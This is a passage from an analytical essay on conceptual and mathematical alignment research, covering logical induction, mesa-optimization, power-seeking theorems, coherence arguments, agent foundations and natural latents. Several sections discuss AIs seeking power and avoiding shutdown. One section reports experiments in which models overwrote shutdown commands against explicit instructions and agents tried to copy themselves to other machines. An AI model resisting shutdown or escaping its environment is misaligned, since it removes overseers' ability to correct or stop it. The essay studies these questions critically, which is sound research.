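When Soares was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor later developed a theory in which two collections have the same size if their members pair off exactly. If you put eight extra items in front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the longer list still pairs off with the original, so adding eight doesn't change its size. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. Removing every number from the list leaves nothing, while removing only those above 8 leaves eight numbers, even though the two removed collections are the same size. By twenty, Soares could think clearly about infinity, though he wasn't as good a mathematician as Cantor.

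This suggests that one sign of progress is that other people can learn the idea and use it without talking nonsense. Michael Faraday's understanding of electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and put the theory into a few equations that any physicist could learn. Another sign is that people can make progress on a question that used to confuse them. According to Soares, serious people discussing AI risk in 1998 would say that the economy was already superintelligent, or that we could just unplug a dangerous machine. By 2018 a 14-year-old could avoid most of that confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

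The AI example is weaker because a shared vocabulary may stop people arguing in circles even if it is misleading, whereas Maxwell's equations also predicted measurements. Cantor's and Maxwell's ideas spread in mathematical form, which counts against doing without mathematics.

### Shimi's two traps

Adam Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, understands the appeal of mathematics. An informal argument can seem to explain everything until a colleague questions one of its terms, and then there may be nothing left that others can use. That kind of question can't undo a theorem. But he warns of two traps.

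He calls the first *obsessive formalization*. Researchers hurry to write down a definition, feel relieved to be doing mathematics again, and study the definition without checking whether it fits the idea they started with. Shimi did this himself with goal-directedness, the extent to which a system pursues goals. He proposed scoring each possible goal on four numbers. They measured how complex the goal is, how reliably the system reaches it in different environments, how quickly it does so, and how well the goal explains what the system does. The last score used the formula

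deviation = (value of the best action − value of the chosen action) / value of the best action

averaged over the system's actions. If the best action is worth 10 and the system chooses one worth 8, the deviation is 0.2.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out that adding the same amount to every value leaves the goal unchanged, because the system would still prefer the same actions. But if we add 90, the two values become 100 and 98 and the deviation drops to 0.02, so the same behaviour seems to fit the same goal ten times better. Wentworth told Shimi not to concentrate on this one flaw, because the formula contained many other arbitrary choices. If several formulas seem to capture an idea equally well but disagree, at least one is wrong, and nobody yet understands the idea well enough to measure it. Shimi at first defended his scores as a useful starting point, but came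 to agree with Wentworth after they talked privately.

The second trap is to judge a definition by the standards of pure mathematics, which include sophistication, elegance and generality. In Shimi's experience, most deconfusion needs only simple mathematical objects such as graphs and probability distributions. He allows that Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism may be an exception, and that advanced mathematics can help later, when researchers study what a definition implies. An elegant model that leaves out a crucial detail is only a simplified version of the idea. And if a problem only ever arises in ordinary space, there is little point in generalizing the definition to the weakest axioms under which it makes sense.

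Shimi's advice is for people who, like him, are too fond of mathematics. He tells researchers from philosophy and the social sciences to build more mathematical models instead.

### Wentworth's three uses

Wentworth thinks the arguments for a definition should work like a set of equations with a single solution. Suppose we want to measure how much we learn when an event of probability p happens. We might ask that a certain event teach us nothing and that a rarer event teach us more. The formula 1/p − 1 meets both conditions, but so do infinitely many others. If we also ask that the information from two independent events add up, we need

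f(p × q) = f(p) + f(q)

and 1/p − 1 fails. It gives 1 for one coin landing heads and 3 for two coins, when the answer for two should be 2. The only formulas left are multiples of −log p, and choosing among those is just choosing a unit. Someone who had stopped at the first two conditions could have proved many correct theorems about 1/p − 1 that had little to do with information.

To find such conditions, Wentworth starts with one use of a concept, because it is easier to see what matters in a particular case. He then tries to apply the definition to other uses that are as different from each other as possible. He doesn't expect to understand a concept well with fewer than three uses, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. A definition that works for three uses could still fail for a fourth, but the rule would probably have helped Shimi, who wrote a post arguing that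 he could study goal-directedness without looking at its uses and later decided that this was wrong.

The later paper *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on a method for inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour, and gives algorithms for calculating it. In that method, the probability of an action depends on the differences between the values of actions, so adding 90 to every value would not change the probabilities, and Wentworth's specific objection no longer applies. But an algorithm for computing the measure can't settle whether it picks out the systems we should worry about.

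### Logical induction, from puzzle to theorem

Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. This seems to make the twin prime conjecture, which is the same claim for a distance of two, more likely. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory doesn't help us work out how much more likely. The theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it.

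The puzzle was hard partly because it wasn't clear what would count as a solution. Over the years people had suggested many properties that a good reasoner should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues list 17. For example, about 30 percent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 30 percent should be true. If it has no quick way to calculate a distant digit of π, it should give a probability of about 10 percent to that digit being a 7. Some of the suggested properties conflict, though each sounds reasonable. For instance, people wanted a reasoner to become certain of a claim about all numbers as it sees more and more cases of it, but no computable method can do this and also have beliefs that are logically consistent in the limit.

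Garrabrant and colleagues replaced most of the list with a single condition. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and a reasoner who gives the claim a probability of 70 percent has to buy and sell shares at 70 cents. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process publishes proofs day by day. A trader is a procedure that looks at the prices and decides what to buy and sell. Let

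V(n, w) = the value of the trader's cash and shares after n days, if w is the correct list of which claims are true

where w can be any list that the proofs published by day n haven't yet visibly ruled out. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if V never falls below some fixed amount but can rise above any amount.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader never has more than $10 at risk. After 1,000 days it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and it gains another 50 cents every day. A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to plan its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This limit is essential because anyone who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't could exploit the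 reasoner. Traditional arguments for probability theory have no such limit and require that nobody can exploit the reasoner.

Garrabrant and colleagues still had to prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion. The problem is circular because the prices depend on trades that depend on the prices. Consider the claim "this claim's price is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents the claim is true and traders should buy it, while at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there is no price at which it stops trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at 45 cents and sells at 55 must do nothing at some price in between.

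The algorithm combines the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the large trader has essentially nothing to gain. It also caps each trader's losses. If one trader could make unlimited profits, the large trader could too, since the others could not lose enough to cancel them. But the prices prevent this, so no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner.

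Ten of the other properties on the list follow from the criterion. One consequence is that the probability of each claim must eventually settle down. If its price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy low, sell high, and make at least 20 cents each time. A reasoner that meets the criterion also learns patterns before anyone can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The reasoner will eventually expect one of those outputs for each new input, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program on it.

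Many separately proposed properties follow from this one condition, which is good evidence that it captures something real. Wentworth asks for this kind of evidence, and the existence theorem alone would not have provided it. Soares says he was excited less by any theorem or algorithm in the paper than by the change it showed from a few years earlier, when nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle.

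The theory has clear limits. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources badly, may take extremely long to reach good beliefs, and doesn't decide what is worth thinking about. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues add that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent, so a better explanation may exist. The theory is a good example of a cleared-up concept, but it is much weaker evidence that clearing up concepts leads to safe AI.

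### Mesa-optimization, an idea that stayed informal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave researchers a vocabulary for trained systems that pursue unintended targets, a year after Soares admitted his confusion about "optimization". It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search took place in its designer's mind. Training is itself a search, and if it produces a network that also runs a search, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*.

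Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to navigate mazes, with a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the AI might skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. The developers rewarded what they wanted, but the AI learned a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this an *inner alignment* problem. If the developers had rewarded the wrong thing, that would be an *outer alignment* problem. People who confuse the two might keep trying to improve the reward when the reward isn't at fault.

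The idea became influential without a theorem or an exact definition. Shimi counts it as deconfusion because it gave people a new way to divide up the alignment problem. But the definition of an optimizer does less well when we test it on several uses, as Wentworth recommends. It fits a program that plans ahead, and it correctly excludes the bottle cap. It fits evolution badly, since no part of nature explicitly represents genetic fitness. Yet the paper's main analogy is evolution, as the optimizer that produced human brains. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They also assume that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, though they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A network might pursue a dangerous goal through a large collection of learned habits, and the definition would miss it. We can therefore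 use the vocabulary to describe the danger, but not to decide whether a particular network is a mesa-optimizer.

### Must a clear idea become mathematics?

One commenter told Shimi that once you are no longer confused about something, you should be able to formalize it without much more effort, and that being unable to is a warning sign. The commenter borrowed a test from Yudkowsky, which is whether you understand a property well enough to write a computer program that has it. The program needn't do anything useful, because it is only there to check your understanding. On this view, some formal work that looks premature or unnecessary is a way for researchers to check whether an idea has become clear.

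Shimi agreed that once a concept is fully clear, people should be able to write it as a mathematical model or a program. But he pointed out that alignment researchers get a lot of use from ideas that are not yet that clear, such as deception, or the claim that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same means. How clear an idea has to be depends on what you want to do with it. You need an exact definition to put a concept into a program, but perhaps not to notice that a training plan ignores inner alignment. Shimi also argued that formal work gets its value from repeated comparison with informal intuitions. Of three well-known formal projects the commenter had mentioned, he thought only Wentworth's work on abstraction had a reputation for fully clarifying its concept.

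By the end they disagreed mainly about when a partly clear idea is worth having. The commenter's test can suggest that an idea is confused, but passing it doesn't show that the idea is clear. If nobody can formalize mesa-optimization, that suggests some confusion remains, and the trouble with evolution and internal search supports this. But Shimi easily wrote formulas for goal-directedness while he was still confused about it.

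### Can outsiders tell?

Without an agreed test, it is hard for anyone outside the group to judge its progress. Soares conceded in 2018 that people had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. He added that the answer to a confusion usually sounds obvious once stated, which is one reason such work is hard to publish. Shimi is more optimistic. He thinks deconfusion is easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research, because people do it for a purpose and can see whether it helps. But he allows any purpose, including curiosity, and it is unclear how an outsider could check whether a researcher's curiosity has been satisfied correctly.

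In the 2026 online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician described colleagues who feared that AI was making their life's work pointless. Someone asked which important alignment problems were still open, hoping to present them to mathematicians. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers behind logical induction, replied that he didn't think "you can feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". In his experience, people don't seem inclined to work on a large unresolved question for years, keep their basic concepts provisional, and still make cumulative progress. He joked that this sounded as if only a special genius like himself could understand the real problem, and offered other explanations, including that he might be deluded.

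His explanation could be right, since Faraday's ideas were also hard to pass on before Maxwell. But it gives outsiders no way to tell a deep problem that few people can see from a confused one. Another participant thought many of the problems were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. One example was *counterlogicals*, statements about what would be true if some false piece of mathematics were true. Nothing in ordinary logic corresponds to them, so someone first has to work out philosophically which properties they should have. The first participant still thought progress was possible, provided people can find tractable versions of the problems that remain relevant to AI.

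Benson-Tilsen's remark is also hard to reconcile with Soares's 2018 account of progress. Soares expected the understanding of alignment to eventually become simple enough to pass on, and said that MIRI's newer work already depended less on hiring people with unusually similar research taste. By that standard, researchers haven't yet cleared up the central problems if they still can't direct capable mathematicians to them.

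## Does a theorem answer the question that was asked?

Soares's example of "reasoning about the real world" shows how a flawless proof could rest on a definition that misses the danger. Critics have made this complaint about two sets of theorems often used in arguments for AI risk. Alex Turner and his co-authors proved theorems that are supposed to show that most goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. The so-called coherence theorems are supposed to show that any capable agent must maximize expected utility, which means acting as if it scored every outcome and chose the action with the highest average score. In both cases, people argue more about whether the mathematics describes the AI systems that companies build than about whether it is correct.

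### Four rooms and two doors

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued informally that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics replied that people who tell such stories are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute by proving what the best strategies usually look like.

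In a small example, an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. The first leads to three rooms, and the agent can settle in any of them. The second leads to a single room. Each room pays a fixed reward every round, and the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the agent knows the rewards and cares about the long run, it goes to the room that pays the most. Each room is equally likely to be that room, so the agent takes the first door three times in four. With *a* rooms behind the first door and *b* behind the second, the chance that it takes the first door is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

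Now suppose the single room represents shutdown. The agent avoids shutdown three times in four, although nobody gave it a goal of surviving, because it has more ways to do well if it stays on.

The theorems don't require random rewards. Suppose shutdown pays 10 and the other rooms pay 2, 4 and 7, so that the agent prefers shutdown. If we swap the 10 with any of the other three numbers, the agent prefers to stay on. Every assignment of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has three rearrangements that favour staying on, and no two such assignments share any of these rearrangements. Turner and colleagues used swaps like these to prove that at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to three quarters for an environment with four end states like the one above.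 They suggest that in Pac-Man, where staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per round. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

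### What the counting assumes

The shutdown result covers agents that follow an optimal policy in a fully observable environment with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expected the key conclusions to generalize. The result also assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. An agent that cared only about the next round would choose between the doors by what was just inside each one, so it would take each door half the time, however many rooms lay beyond.

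Here, "most" means that every rearrangement of a reward function counts equally, but developers don't choose them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption. In a simplified version of his example, a man can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange the four values, and 18 of them make one of the crimes his favourite. This is the same three in four as with the doors, but it doesn't show that he was likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. Thorstad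 expects that training won't pick an intelligent system's values at random either.

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If we put nine such rooms behind the second door, the best of the twelve rooms is behind that door three times in four, so the agent now usually chooses the equivalent of shutdown. If this reasoning is sound, developers could remove the danger by adding harmless rooms. A natural reply is that a sensible agent would see that the nine rooms are practically the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that reply, but it means that the outcome depends on the agent's values rather than the number of states.

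This seems to me a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad is less convincing about what training does instil. He reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused for the right moral reasons, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task.

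Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring training into the theory. They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume the agent learns one of them. They then prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it has the choice. This is closer to the question people care about, because it concerns an agent that has done well in training and then meets something unfamiliar. But it still requires an assumption about which of the compatible goals training tends to produce, and mathematics alone can't supply that assumption.

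### From theorem to warning

Turner and colleagues drew practical conclusions themselves. They wrote that agents which maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, and conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In the same discussion, they said they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Turner (2022) went further in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, writing that because most goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction".

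Others repeated the idea with varying care. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes mathematical findings that many idealised agents would seek power and avoid deactivation, but adds that it is unclear how well these apply to real systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticises research on AI scheming, summarises the concern as the idea that a model can best achieve *whatever* objective it has by gathering power, because this maximises the return averaged over all possible reward functions. But the strategy with the highest average return isn't best for every objective. In the example with the doors, one agent in four does best by shutting down.

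Early on, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had told Turner in an online exchange that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. Ngo argued that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy would be impossibly complex, need infinite computing power, and be more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner answered that physicists learn something by treating a cow as a sphere before they add the details. Ngo replied that a simplified model can also mislead, and that this one described a different phenomenon from the one Turner wanted to understand. Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right, and that ignoring him had made the work much less useful.

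By 2024 Turner's criticism was harsher. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he accepted the claim that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek to maximize reward. He now describes reward as a tool that controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A network that earned a lot of reward in training need not seek reward, so we may learn little about it from a theorem about the policies that maximize a reward function.

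He also quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against counting arguments in general. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from examples. Almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to other sums, because the examples don't restrict what a function outputs elsewhere. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect a network that can't add, but in fact such networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen. In a footnote, Turner includes two of his own papers among the irrelevant counting arguments.

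Turner's retraction was limited. He still likes the theorems, and thinks the extension with Tadepalli has a better chance of applying to real agents because it covers many ways of making decisions besides optimal ones. The 2024 essay excludes systems that people deliberately train to be agentic. When a commenter asked about training powerful AIs for a very long time on whether they achieve outcomes, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though he didn't think it would obviously lead to disaster.

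Researchers have also tested the conclusion directly. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which models working through maths problems were told midway to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even after being explicitly told not to. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research have each seen agents try to avoid shutdown under difficult test conditions, and in a few cases agents tried to copy themselves to another machine. These results support the warning more than the theorem, because we would see the same behaviour if training had simply taught the models to finish their tasks despite interruptions, an explanation that doesn't depend on counting reward functions.

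### Must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

Suppose someone prefers cocoa to tea, coffee to cocoa, and tea to coffee, and will pay 10 cents to swap a drink for one they like better. If they start with tea, they pay for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea again. They now have the drink they started with and 30 cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. Their strategy is *dominated*, meaning that they could have chosen another that left them better off.

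Coherence arguments generalize from such cases. The reasoning is that a capable agent wouldn't throw away money like this, and that theorems show only agents that maximize expected utility are sure to avoid it. Many arguments for AI risk then start from an agent that pursues a single objective as far as it can.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The best-known candidate, the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. It doesn't prove that an agent who violates the axioms will follow a dominated strategy. That requires a separate argument for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the argument fails for *completeness*, the axiom that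 for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

People often seem to violate completeness. For example, someone might be unable to choose between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo. A $500 raise for the Lisbon job doesn't settle it, though they would rather have Lisbon with the raise than without. No set of scores fits these preferences. If neither job is better, Lisbon and Oslo must have the same score, but then the raise would give Lisbon the higher score, and they would prefer it to Oslo.

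This person is vulnerable to a money pump. They might swap Lisbon with the raise for Oslo, and then swap Oslo for Lisbon without the raise, which leaves them $500 worse off. But they can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up Lisbon with the raise, they would refuse Lisbon without it and stay with Oslo. They can follow this rule without ever deciding how much they like Oslo compared with Lisbon.

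Some commenters objected to the title of *there are no coherence theorems*. One called it plainly wrong, because the theorems Thornley discusses are real theorems. Another complained that he had defined "coherence theorem" too strictly. On Eliezer Yudkowsky's looser definition, a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids some particular kind of self-defeating behavior has some particular kind of consistency. Plenty of theorems meet that definition, but most of them don't show that the agent maximizes expected utility.

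The first commenter's better point was that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness. Thornley's protective rule makes a person's later choices depend on earlier ones. Someone who refuses to swap Oslo for Lisbon looks from then on like someone who prefers Oslo. An observer who saw only that series of choices could describe the choices with scores. An agent with incomplete preferences might therefore behave much like a maximizer in any single run, even if it would have chosen differently after another history.

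LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, an index of the dispute, lists two posts that show why it matters what the scores apply to. Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can score entire histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that gives 1 to the history with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. In this sense every agent maximizes expected utility, so saying that an agent does so predicts nothing about its behaviour.

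John Wentworth and David Lorell rule this out in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* by scoring only the final state of the world. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. This policy is best from every starting point only if all states have the same score. If the agent prefers some final states to others, staying put will sometimes leave it in a worse state than it could have reached. The theorem does exclude some behaviour, but it assumes that the agent cares only about the final state, and someone who keeps promises also cares how that state is reached.

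Thornley seems to be right that the theorem people wanted does not exist. The existing theorems require either complete preferences or a limit on what the agent may care about. To find out whether training produces systems that meet either condition, we would have to study training.

### Can agent foundations do without experiments?

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, doesn't think experiments would help answer questions like these at present. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he says that being asked what experiments he has planned feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He describes the field as neither really mathematics nor really science. A mathematician can study axioms that correspond to nothing, whereas Altair wants to understand something real. But his methods are almost entirely mathematical. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and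 trying to formulate and prove theorems, and he is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

He gives two reasons. First, powerful agents don't exist yet, and he says present AI models don't display what he wants to understand. Second, he believes people already have the information they need. They know the mathematics of computation and the algorithms that train AI systems, and they have spent their lives among other agents. They don't yet understand what follows from this information, just as the truth of a conjecture already follows from the axioms before anyone proves it.

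Altair's model is the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without checking against reality, and they developed much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers. Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the general theory of computation without inventing the transistor. He also claims that Alan Turing wrote his 1936 paper in order to build better computers.

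An anonymous commenter replied to the essay that experiments are how we find out whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything. Most elegant mathematics never finds a use, the critic argued, but we mostly hear about the exceptions. Computation may also be an unusually easy concept to formalize, so Altair can't assume that agency will be similar. Researchers can already study people and current AI models as agents. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous system.

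The critic also pointed out that Altair can't learn just by thinking how far the AI systems we want to align are well described as agents. People fit that description only in some ways. The critic had earlier written a post asking what coherence arguments prove, and now asked whether Altair had a complete answer and really needed no new data to find one.

Altair replied that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it. After a little over three years he didn't yet have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took several more. This is a reasonable defence of early work, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check for an indefinite period.

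Another commenter defended thinking from first principles, citing Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, yet nobody concludes that experimenting is hopeless. The critic answered that those theories succeeded because people tested them and repaired or discarded the ones that failed. Both seem right, since the examples show that good concepts can come before the data, but not that anyone could have recognised them as good without testing them against data.

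Commenters challenged the Turing example. They recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had designed his machines to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, which asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement is provable. The practical work on computers came later. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version and was happy for people to flag it. The correction weakens his account of Turing's motives more than his main argument, because a definition that also suits a purpose it wasn't invented for is some evidence that it captured something real.

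A different commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, arguing that both fields choose subjects that experiments can't reach. String theorists study energies far beyond any accelerator, the argument went, and agent-foundations researchers study idealised superintelligences. Altair called this a misconception and said he wants a general theory of agency that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter asked to see some of these predictions.

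Altair's answer is hard to reconcile with his essay, which says that he can't usefully experiment on existing models because they don't display the phenomenon. If the finished theory will make predictions about current systems, then observations of those systems are already evidence about which definitions are promising. His claim about existing models is also weaker than when he wrote it, because several groups have since watched agents resist shutdown.

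### What would show that a definition fits

One participant in the discussion predicted that large language models, without any special training, would be reasonably good at predicting data from the distribution behind Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs. He reported that they apparently are. He admitted that the connection to theory was very loose, and the prediction is more about learning than about agency. The result is still the right kind of evidence, because the prediction could have been wrong.

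A prediction is more useful if rival explanations contradict it. "Some agents will resist shutdown" follows from both Omohundro's informal argument and Turner's theorems, so observing it wouldn't show whether Turner's definition of power adds anything. Dreamland suggests a sharper test, in which researchers keep an agent's task fixed and vary how many harmless states it can reach after it gives up control. If counting options explains the agent's behaviour, it should give up control more often as that number grows. If it resists only because it wants to finish the task, the number should have no effect.

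Agreement between independent definitions is another sign that they capture the right concept. In the 1930s Alonzo Church defined computation using functions, Turing defined it using imaginary machines, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same calculations. This agreement persuaded people that both had found the right concept, which no theorem about Turing machines alone could have done. The list of properties that follow from logical induction's criterion gives it some support of this kind.

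Two careful attempts to define power formally disagree in some cases. Turner and colleagues compare their definition with *empowerment*, an earlier measure based on information theory, and find cases in which theirs matches intuition and empowerment doesn't. Theirs may well be the better definition. Thorstad adds that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses in which AI might disempower humanity, and that Turner's definition of power matches none of them. For example, an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales is seeking power in Turner's sense.

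Engineers can also test a definition by building something with it. Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make agents easier to switch off. Developers would train an agent to have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, like the person who can't rank Lisbon and Oslo, but to prefer doing well in a run of any given length. Such an agent should be unwilling to give up anything to delay its shutdown. Thornley and others have tried this with small agents in simple simulated grids. If much more capable agents trained this way still allowed shutdown in situations unlike their training, the concept of completeness would have proved useful to designers, however people define a coherence theorem.

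## What proof catches and what it costs

A proof in Wentworth's work on abstraction recently failed in public. He and David Lorell ask when two minds that make the same predictions must also share concepts. For example, if an AI predicts the behaviour of a gas as well as a physicist does, must it have something inside it that corresponds to temperature? *Natural Latents* (2025) gives their answer in terms of latents, which are hidden variables that someone adds to a model to explain what they observe.

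A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means the observed parts are independent once we know the latent. *Redundancy* means we can read the latent off any one part. Temperature meets both, at least approximately, for a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant one.

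The redundancy condition has a weaker, stochastic version and a stronger, deterministic one. Suppose people toss a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The exact bias is a *stochastic* natural latent. Neither batch reveals it exactly, but once we have seen one batch, the other adds fairly little information about it. Each batch must almost completely settle a *deterministic* natural latent, such as whether the coin favours heads or tails. Deterministic latents give much cleaner theorems, while stochastic ones are easier to look for in data. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof.

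### The claim of August 2025

Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, so the theory needs a measure of error. Wentworth and Lorell used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the actual probabilities P with the probabilities Q that would hold if a condition were exactly true:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes of P × ln(P/Q)

It is zero if P and Q are the same, and it can become very large if something that happens under P is extremely rare under Q.

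*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, posted in August 2025, presented a theorem about two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ whose two redundancy errors are both at most ε. To resample, we work out how likely each value of Λ is given X₂, pick one at random with those probabilities, and use it as a replacement, Λ′. Once we know X₂, X₁ gives no further information about Λ′, so one of the redundancy errors is exactly zero. The theorem was that the other is at most 9ε.

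Wentworth and Lorell first shrank the errors by replacing Λ with a variable that shows the value of Λ with small probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by p and leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so it seemed enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors. For tiny errors, they argued, D is about twice the squared distance between two lists of numbers, the square roots of the probabilities in P and in Q. They connected the two end points of the problem in three steps of equal length, so the total distance was at most three times one step, and squaring the three gave the factor of 9.

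The next day, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), they used this result to prove the theorem they had wanted. They closed the bounty and wrote that they expected the result to be foundational for basically all their later work on natural latents.

### A fire alarm that breaks the theorem

A simpler example than the one that refuted the theorem shows what is wrong with it. Suppose a building has a fire on a small fraction s of days. The alarm sounds on all of those days, and also on an equal number of days without a fire. Let X₁ record whether there is a fire and X₂ whether the alarm sounds, and let Λ be a copy of X₁. To resample, someone who hears only the alarm guesses whether there is a fire. If the alarm is silent, they guess "no", and if it sounds, they toss a fair coin.

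| Fire (X₁) | Alarm (X₂) | Share of days | Chance that the guess (Λ′) is "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | silent | 1 − 2s | 0 |
| no | sounds | s | 1/2 |
| yes | sounds | s | 1/2 |

Before resampling, X₁ gives Λ exactly, so one redundancy error is zero. The alarm leaves two equally likely answers on a fraction 2s of the days, so the other error is 2s × ln 2, or about 1.39s.

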